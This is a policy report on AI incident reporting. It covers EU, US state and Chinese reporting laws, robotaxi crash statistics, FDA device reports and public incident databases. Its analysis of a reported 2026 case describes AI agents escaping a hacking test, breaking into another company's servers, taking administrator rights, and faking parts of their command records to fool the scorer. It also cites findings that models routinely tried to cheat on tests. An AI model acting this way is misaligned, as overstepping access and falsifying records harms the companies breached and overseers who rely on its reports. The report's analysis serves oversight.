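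Flaw disclosure aims to address flaws before they cause incidents. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, and a way to send each report to every company the flaw might affect. The last proposal matters because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works against other companies' safeguards too.

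Coordinated disclosure comes from computer security. A researcher tells the maker about a flaw privately and publishes it later, when a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Gailmard and colleagues recount that after the Morris worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, the US defence research agency DARPA and Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre to coordinate responses to software flaws.

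Publishing a flaw may help attackers, but delaying publication helps only if a fix is on the way. Wei and Heim note that engineers can often patch a security hole, whereas failures in AI models are probabilistic and harder to remove from the model itself. An embargo on a flaw that nobody can fix might never end. Companies that use the model can still protect people in the meantime. For example, a pharmacy that learns of the faulty conversion can stop its chatbot from answering dosing questions that afternoon, long before the developer retrains the model.

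## What the law requires developers to report

Governments have begun to require reports of some AI incidents, mostly those involving severe harm. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act introduces its reporting duties in stages. China has no general duty to report AI incidents, but its rules on cybersecurity incidents cover everything on a network, including online AI services.

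| | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, general-purpose models (Article 55) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | China (cybersecurity incidents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | December 2027 or August 2028, after a postponement | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | November 2025 |
| Who reports | Developers ("providers") | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Network operators |
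| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Incident rated "relatively major" or worse |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
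| Recipient | Market surveillance authority of the country concerned | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, the police or another suitable authority | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Cyberspace authorities; for critical infrastructure, its regulator and the police |
| Published | No individual reports | No individual reports | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the office | No individual reports |
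| Maximum penalty | Set by each member state | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | Fines under China's cybersecurity laws |

### The European Union's two duties

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in machinery. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this excludes near misses. As an example of indirect harm, the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 describes a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis because an AI system misread a scan.

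The Act also requires the developer to investigate the incident after reporting it, assess the risk and take corrective action. The developer must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes. Article 72 requires developers to monitor their high-risk systems after release under a written plan, and deployers who identify a serious incident must tell the developer. As written, these rules cover most of the feedback loop. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

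Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. It requires them to track and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, but sets no deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission has also published a reporting template for these models.

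### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 requires much less. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to give the cause or say what it has changed. It may amend the report if it learns more later, but this is optional. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said the penalty is $1 million per violation, according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters.

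The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, though perhaps with trade secrets removed, as CalMatters (2025) explained before the law took effect. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send legislators and the governor an anonymised yearly summary.

A second reporting channel covers models that the public cannot use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These are due every three months by default, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule. The duty covers OpenAI's unreleased models, but a developer only has to report on what it chose to assess.

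The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's shorter deadline and fines. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as the other two states. It also requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California's SB 53 defines reportable incidents so narrowly that the three sick children in the pharmacy chatbot case would fall far outside the definition. The chatbot could tell 400 parents to give ten times the correct dose without its developer having to report it to the state. Under the EU Act, one seriously ill child could be enough to require a report if the chatbot counts as high-risk. That may depend on whether regulators treat it as a medical device.

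### China and the US federal government

China's cybersecurity rules have by far the shortest deadlines. An incident counts as "relatively major" if, for example, it exposes the personal data of over a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan. Operators that conceal an incident face heavier punishment, while those that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly may face a lighter punishment or none. The duty to report falls on the operator of the affected network, which in a case like the Hugging Face breach would be the victim and not necessarily the developer whose agents did the damage. Separate rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to report illegal content they discover, but this requirement has more to do with censorship than with accidents.

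The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six of them have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor might find an unreported incident, but audits do not replace a duty to report incidents.

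Congress could also weaken the state laws. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it. SB 53 already lets California's office accept compliance with a federal reporting scheme in place of its own, if the federal scheme is about as strict or stricter.

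### Did the Hugging Face breach meet the state definition?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and into another company's servers. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether the state laws would have required OpenAI to report it. A critical safety incident is any one of the following:

1. Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or changes or copies them, without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
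2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

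The breach injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so the first three categories do not apply. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but the third category does not cover a loss of control that leads only to stolen data. That leaves the fourth category, which applies only if all its conditions are met.

Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable that the agents had engaged in deception. The agents got round their restrictions, but in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. The investigation published in August found that some agents had faked parts of their command records, which makes deception much easier to argue. But a lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the agents were mainly trying to fool the test's scorer, and that many openly wrote their plans in their reasoning.

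The agents escaped during a test, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them because it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. ExploitGym was there to measure hacking on an assigned task, and OpenAI had not designed the evaluation to see whether agents would attack a real company.

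Arnold and Llerena consider *materially increased catastrophic risk* the hardest condition to satisfy. It may have been met because the law's list of catastrophic dangers includes a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and a model evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. But the copying of four collections of code is far less harmful than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law also gives no baseline for measuring an increase in risk. If better hacking ability alone were enough, almost every new model would meet the condition.

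Arnold and Llerena concluded that it was unclear whether the laws covered the breach. But at a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson told the site that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This does not identify which condition the breach failed to meet. The first three categories are easy to rule out, so the decision presumably depended on the fourth.

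### A duty that depends on facts only a report would reveal

Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report and before the outside investigators described the faked records, so the office lacked the best evidence when it judged whether the agents had been deceptive. Arnold and Llerena had warned of this problem in July. Whether an event involved deception or showed increased risk often becomes clear only after someone gathers the details, and a reporting duty exists to make the company supply them. If the duty applies only once those questions are answered, it is less useful in unclear cases, where the government most needs it.

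The problem is less severe for the developer, which holds the transcripts and could examine them before deciding whether to report. But the 15 days start only when it *discovers* a critical safety incident. A company that never reads its logs may honestly believe it has nothing to report, even if a careful reading might have found reportable evidence of deception. The state can't easily check a company's decision to report or not.

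On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The suit alleges that the company created a public nuisance by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled people about safety, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI says it has been transparent and will keep working with Bonta's office, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The suit may produce internal documents, but litigation is a slow and hostile way to get information that other companies could have used in July.

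### Would the EU rules have applied?

Article 73 would not have applied, because it was not yet in force and a group of agents taking a hacking test is not a high-risk system under the Act.

Article 55 comes closer to requiring a report because it applies to the model regardless of how it is used, but the incident must still involve one of the four kinds of harm. Copying private code might count as serious harm to property. If the agents took personal data, the breach could have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. But OpenAI could invoke the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model's release, at least for the more capable of the two models, which it had not released.

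The Code of Practice gives the strongest basis for a duty to report, because OpenAI has signed it and it names cyberattacks. A developer has five days to make a first report after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI then, because its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August.

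Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so OpenAI may have sent one even though none is public. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. An earlier incident may be a better test of the EU rules. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May.

### How high the threshold should be

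Supporters of a high threshold worry that a lower one would produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena recount that METR, one of the organisations that later investigated the breach, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt at deception were reportable, a state office would receive thousands of reports about tests that caused no harm, and its staff could easily miss a serious incident. Each report also takes engineers' time, often while they are still containing the problem.

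Confidentiality is another concern. A useful account of how agents escaped may also help an attacker or reveal how a company builds its models. A low reporting threshold can also discourage safety work. If only a risk assessment can trigger a report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the easiest way for a developer to avoid reporting is to do fewer risk assessments.

The argument for a lower threshold starts with the small burden of an SB 53 report, which has only four items. Yet the law requires reports mostly after deaths, injuries or enormous losses. By then, Arnold and Llerena argue, the government would learn little new from a report. Nuclear plants report leaking gaskets so that analysts can find dangerous combinations of faults before a core melts. A law with a threshold of bodily injury collects almost no equivalent evidence about AI.

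Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. They suggest including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and safety or security failures. To address the objection that reporting would be a burden, they would let companies combine less urgent events in periodic reports, and send only a brief notice when a full account would interfere with the response. Minimum testing requirements would remove the incentive to avoid looking for reportable events.

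Their proposal also has a weakness, because "unexpected" depends on what the developer expected. OpenAI's responders let the June run continue although they knew that agents were moving through the network. An agency would have to turn these criteria into rules, and Arnold and Llerena want it to have narrow powers to do so. The most practical triggers would be facts that staff can observe without judging a model's motives, such as an agent reaching a network its developer had closed to it.

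An OpenAI team saw exactly that around 26 May. If the law had included such a trigger with the present 15-day deadline, California would have heard about it by about 10 June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Even if the state had done nothing with the information, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what the team had seen, and the leaders who handled the July server failure might then have known about it.

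OpenAI has also proposed a change, though a smaller one. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Its proposed definition covers conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information. This would cover the July breach, but probably not the message board and the stolen administrator rights of June, which affected only OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI would therefore probably not have to report such incidents, even though these ones gave weeks of warning before the breach.

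### What California may change

On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that his administration drew up with four outside experts. The recommendations would expand the reporting of safety incidents to government agencies and cut the deadline for reporting critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know about incidents that a company has not reported.

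Other proposals would let the state act on what it learns. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists proposals for independent testing throughout training and use, and for verified procedures for shutting models down. Under the proposals, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The experts also suggest that officials consider assigning evaluators to companies. Companies now choose their own evaluators, and a METR employee told a state hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

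The 48-hour deadline would have made no difference in July. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and announced this the next day, sooner than California, New York or the EU would have required. The delays came earlier, because the company failed to notice the attack, and a deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten such delays. A 48-hour deadline could help a great deal in other cases, for example if a developer learned that its agents still had access to a hospital's network. The first report would often be wrong or incomplete, so the rule also needs to require follow-up reports, as the EU's Code does but SB 53 does not.

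These are recommendations, and only the legislature can change SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 1, on 7 December. It would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The disclosure requirement matters more for cases like Hugging Face, which had no casualties. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work quickly with legislators on "full incident reporting".

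Wiener believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after critics called its concerns hypothetical.

### What happens to a report once it arrives

A lower threshold would bring more reports to sort. In their study of how to put SB 53 into practice, Singer and colleagues list the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. One member of their writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which has to make that choice. The group advises the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the organisations that can evaluate models. Under their "trust but verify" approach, an incident report would start an inquiry that includes checking the developer's account of the cause.

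SB 53 requires the office to review reports from developers and allows it to review reports from the public. Both groups can use the same confidential portal, which Cal OES describes on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Public reports will probably be vaguer and include more false alarms, but they may be the only sign of an event that a developer decided not to report. If the office ignored them to save time, it would lose its main check on those decisions.

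If the first yearly summary lists no incidents, the models may have been safe, the reporting threshold may have been high, or companies may not have reported. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Arnold and Llerena worry that reports will go to an agency with no power to act on them. The office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Arnold and Llerena think the federal government is usually best placed to handle threats to national security, and they criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of developers' internal risk assessments. They also want information exchanges with allies. Article 78(5) of the EU Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries that sign an agreement,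 so the US government could eventually receive a report filed in the EU.

SB 53 does not list companies at risk among the recipients of incident reports, although Arnold and Llerena propose letting governments warn them where appropriate. For a week, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken into its servers. Even if OpenAI had filed a report with California that week, the law would not have required anyone to tell Hugging Face.

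## Driving and medicine: where AI failures already have to be reported

California's frontier AI law has been in force for less than a year, but two older US reporting duties cover some AI systems. Companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Makers of medical devices have had to report injuries and malfunctions since the 1980s, whether or not the device contains AI. The driving reports now allow a fairly good estimate of how one company's cars compare with human drivers, which isn't possible with the medical reports.

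### Who must report a crash

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, collects crash reports from named manufacturers and operators under its Standing General Order. The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least under certain conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls the speed, but the driver must pay attention throughout. A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash meets the other conditions in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

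| Deadline | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | A death, a person taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist struck, an airbag deployed or a vehicle towed away | The same, except tow-aways |
| 15th of the following month | Other crashes with damage above $1,000, or less if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

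The reporting deadline is counted from when the company receives notice of the crash. A news story or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not checked it. Late, incomplete or false reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes the reports with the company's name, though companies may ask to keep three fields confidential, including the written account of the crash.

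The latest amendment took effect in June 2025 and mostly eased the reporting requirements. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the amendment replaced a one-day deadline with the five-day one. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, it also added the damage threshold for minor crashes and ended most duplicate reports of the same crash.

The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, and the raw incident counts are misleading without that figure. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports 537 incidents involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and classifies the trend in harm as increasing. But Waymo, which accounts for 68% of the reports, tripled the distance it drove without a human driver, from about 40 million miles in 2024 to roughly 120 million in 2025, while incidents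 across the industry did not quite double. The reporting threshold also rose halfway through 2025, so the two totals cannot show whether the driving got safer.

### From crash reports to a crash rate

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did so in a July 2026 preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers began with 1,692 crash records from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these, for example because the event happened in a car park or a human was driving. They then read the accounts of the remaining 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. 159 crashes passed or might have passed this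 test, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

The calculation itself is short:

Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 50.0 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 901,525 crashes ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

The ratio is 0.32, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about √(1/64 + 1/901,525), or 0.125. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction means dividing and multiplying the ratio by 1.28 to get the limits. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the first term, which reflects Waymo's data, so narrowing the interval would take more Waymo miles rather than more data on human drivers.

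| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Side-on and angled collisions | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Running into the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Crashes with a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

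The last row is consistent with anything from far fewer crashes with cyclists to far more. Rates of fatal crashes are even harder to compare. Waymo had no fatal crash in the 50 million miles, but human drivers were involved in only one per 45 million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo's rate could have been as high as 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 0.022.

Waymo's own researchers got a similar overall result in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) counted crashes with a reported injury, a deployed airbag or a suspected serious injury. Injury crashes were 79% less frequent than for human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The largest reduction was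 in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (interval 87% to 99%) and crashes with airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types.

Waymo has since extended the figures to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, using the same published methods. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. It also reports nine injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65. This largely answers the question that three crashes were too few to settle. The IIHS analysis is independent, but it also relies on Waymo for the number of miles.

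### Objections to the human benchmark

The most common objection is that the average driver sets a low standard. Streetsblog NYC makes it in the headline *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). Teoh and colleagues accept that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo answers that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

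*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a stricter comparison, based on insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent car models with modern safety features. This addresses the worry about old cars, but not the one about drunk drivers. The average driver is a reasonable benchmark if robotaxis replace trips people would have driven themselves. If robotaxis mostly replace taxis, the right comparison is with taxi drivers, but Waymo notes that no public data exist for them.

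Less obvious choices can change the benchmark even more. For human drivers in San Francisco, the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and counts only crashes that the police recorded. Waymo uses a smaller area and gives more weight to the parts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. It also corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. That correction multiplies the benchmark by about 1.5, so most of the fivefold gap must come from the other differences.

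Waymo's current rate in the city, 0.67, is 47% below even the lower benchmark of 1.27. The two figures cover different periods, and the comparison is tilted against Waymo because its figure includes every alleged injury. The finding that Waymo's rate is lower therefore looks solid, but the exact percentage depends heavily on the method.

Part of the difference in injuries comes from empty cars rather than driving skill. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, nobody was in the car, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure somebody. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but Teoh and colleagues point out that it could disappear if robotaxis add traffic. These results don't cover freeway driving and may not apply to other cities or companies.

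### Traps in the crash files

To include companies that keep their mileage secret, Jang looked at the types of crashes that occurred. Among human drivers, the number of vehicles that rear-end another equals the number that are rear-ended, because each such crash has one of each. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle 0.12 times for every time they were rear-ended (interval 0.05 to 0.23). Without the dominant operator the ratio was 0.14, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45. This method cannot show whether a company's cars crash often. It also assumes that the cars do not provoke others into hitting them, for instance by braking abruptly.

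Jang also found problems in the federal files that could easily mislead an analyst. Waymo records a driverless car as having no operator, whereas Cruise, owned by General Motors, recorded a remote one. A search for crashes with no operator therefore returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Towing is a poor sign of a crash's severity, because companies also tow cars that have little damage but cannot resume driving on their own.

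A deeper problem is that the companies write the crash accounts themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. A language model that read only the written accounts agreed in seven of them. Jang concludes that the model picked up the operators' framing, even though it was told to go by the contact alone. Human readers may be less easily influenced, but the IIHS researchers also relied on these accounts, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all of them. The researchers call their method unsustainable as the number of crashes grows, and want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and place.

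### One recall and one misleading report

The reports can also lead to repairs, even without a crash rate. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi developer, after identifying 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow ones and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. In August Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles and was due to update them all by the end of the month, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The public account does not include how NHTSA learned of each crash, but Avride is one of the companies the order requires to report.

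Sixteen similar crashes were enough to reveal a fault in how the cars changed lanes. Avride also said that its number of incidents per mile had steadily fallen. Outsiders cannot check that from the federal reports, which do not include mileage.

The order also misses dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. In July 2026 NHTSA's head told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles, as Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports. The order can require a report when a robotaxi dents a bumper but not when it only delays an ambulance, even though the delay may do more harm.

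On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging. That omission concealed the fault that engineers and regulators most needed to know about, because the other driver largely caused the first impact, while Cruise's software caused the dragging.

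California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In a separate settlement with federal prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The fines were small for a company of that size, and losing the permits did far more damage.

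Regulators could establish the truth because the crash happened on a public street, an ambulance came, and the car had recorded video. Even so, Cruise's crash rate remains unknown. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 police-reportable crashes involving its driverless cars, but they had no mileage data to calculate a rate.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that looks for disease in scans. A manufacturer must report within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same applies to a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The manufacturer must report within five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries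 to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

On paper this is broader than the frontier AI laws, because the malfunction rule covers events that hurt nobody. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, for about 950 AI devices that the agency authorised between 2010 and 2023. Most of the reports concerned a handful of products. The database does not record how often doctors used each device, so the reports don't establish that those products were the most dangerous or that the others were safe.

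Babic and colleagues also argue that the reporting system suits devices that break, but AI can fail without breaking. A model's accuracy may drop because the patients it is used on differ from those in its training data, or because the link between the data and the disease changes over time. It may also give different answers for nearly identical patients.

Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner and its software begins to miss 8% of tumours, up from 5%. Each missed tumour looks like the earlier misses. The radiologist has no malfunction to report and may not learn of the tumour for a year. Only a comparison across hundreds of patients would reveal the change, and a form about a single event has no place to record it. A duty to report therefore does little good unless someone is also required to measure how often the software misses tumours.

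### What chatbots and agents lack

A car crash may be more obvious than a wrong dose from a pharmacy chatbot because a crash happens at a definite time and place, usually leaves damage, and often brings police, who have no stake in the company.

Exposure is also easier to measure for cars, since every mile carries some risk of a crash. Most of a general-purpose chatbot's conversations could never poison a child, so the developer would have to count only the questions about doses. Waymo runs its own cars and holds their sensor data, whereas several companies each hold part of the chatbot's record. Driving researchers could also draw on decades of police records of human crashes, but nobody keeps a comparable count of the wrong doses that pharmacists give over the phone.

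Level 2 driver assistance shows how much these conditions matter. Companies report its crashes to the same regulator, under the same order and on the same form as robotaxi crashes, but private owners drive the cars, and many of the cars send back little or no data. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it, and that companies with better data links may report more crashes because they know about more of them. Compulsory reporting did not solve this problem, and a chatbot developer that depends on parents to complain has much the same one.

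AI agents that a developer runs on its own computers are more like robotaxis than customer-owned cars, because the developer operates them and holds the logs. It can count both the runs and the times an agent got onto a forbidden network. A regulator could ask for both numbers now, which would avoid NHTSA's mistake of collecting crash reports without the miles driven. Once customers run the agents on their own systems, the developer, like a carmaker, may not learn of a failure unless the customer reports it.

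## The public databases of AI incidents

No agency collects reports of chatbot and agent failures the way NHTSA collects reports of robotaxi crashes. Researchers mostly turn to three public databases: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository. All three depend heavily on journalists. If no newspaper wrote about the children whom the pharmacy chatbot poisoned, the databases would probably not include the case.

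| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit | OECD | A small public-interest initiative |
| Paid for by | Donations, grants and sponsors | OECD, which its member countries fund | Mostly volunteers' time and donations |
| Source of entries | Articles and documents that people submit | News articles from a commercial service | Public submissions and volunteers' research |
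| Who decides what goes in | Human editors | Language models | Volunteers |
| Size | Records numbered up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 | About 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 | More than 1,000 incidents and controversies |
| Download | Complete | Up to 100 results at a time | Spreadsheet |

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists three board members and two editors who handle submissions, Sean McGregor and Daniel Atherton. McGregor founded the database and is its executive director. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, provides engineers and other support.

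Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article but sometimes an academic paper, court filing or social media post. An editor then opens a new incident record or adds the report to an existing one. Atherton and McGregor give editors a 60-second checklist. The title, author, date and text must match the source, the report must describe a specific event, and the harm must go beyond ordinary friction. Editors must also check that they have not mistaken a later article or lawsuit for a new event.

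The number of reports in the AI Incident Database has roughly doubled in two years. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues counted over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By May 2026 the database had 6,173 reports, according to McGregor. Anyone can contribute, but contributions are very uneven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counts 5,866 submissions in spring 2026, from 123 named people and an unknown number of anonymous ones. Atherton alone had contributed 3,336 of them, or 57%, so what one editor reads strongly affects what the database contains.

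The database gained 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 from May to July. By mid-November, the numbering had risen by another 210. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns readers not to treat clusters of new records as a measure of how often incidents occur, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research.

In his example, reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo led him to read the local press and then search back in time for cases that foreign media had ignored. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, including 14 of the 25 incidents in his category for political influence operations. Without that search, the category would have been less than half the size. Some of the other new records also described old events, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland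 in 2021.

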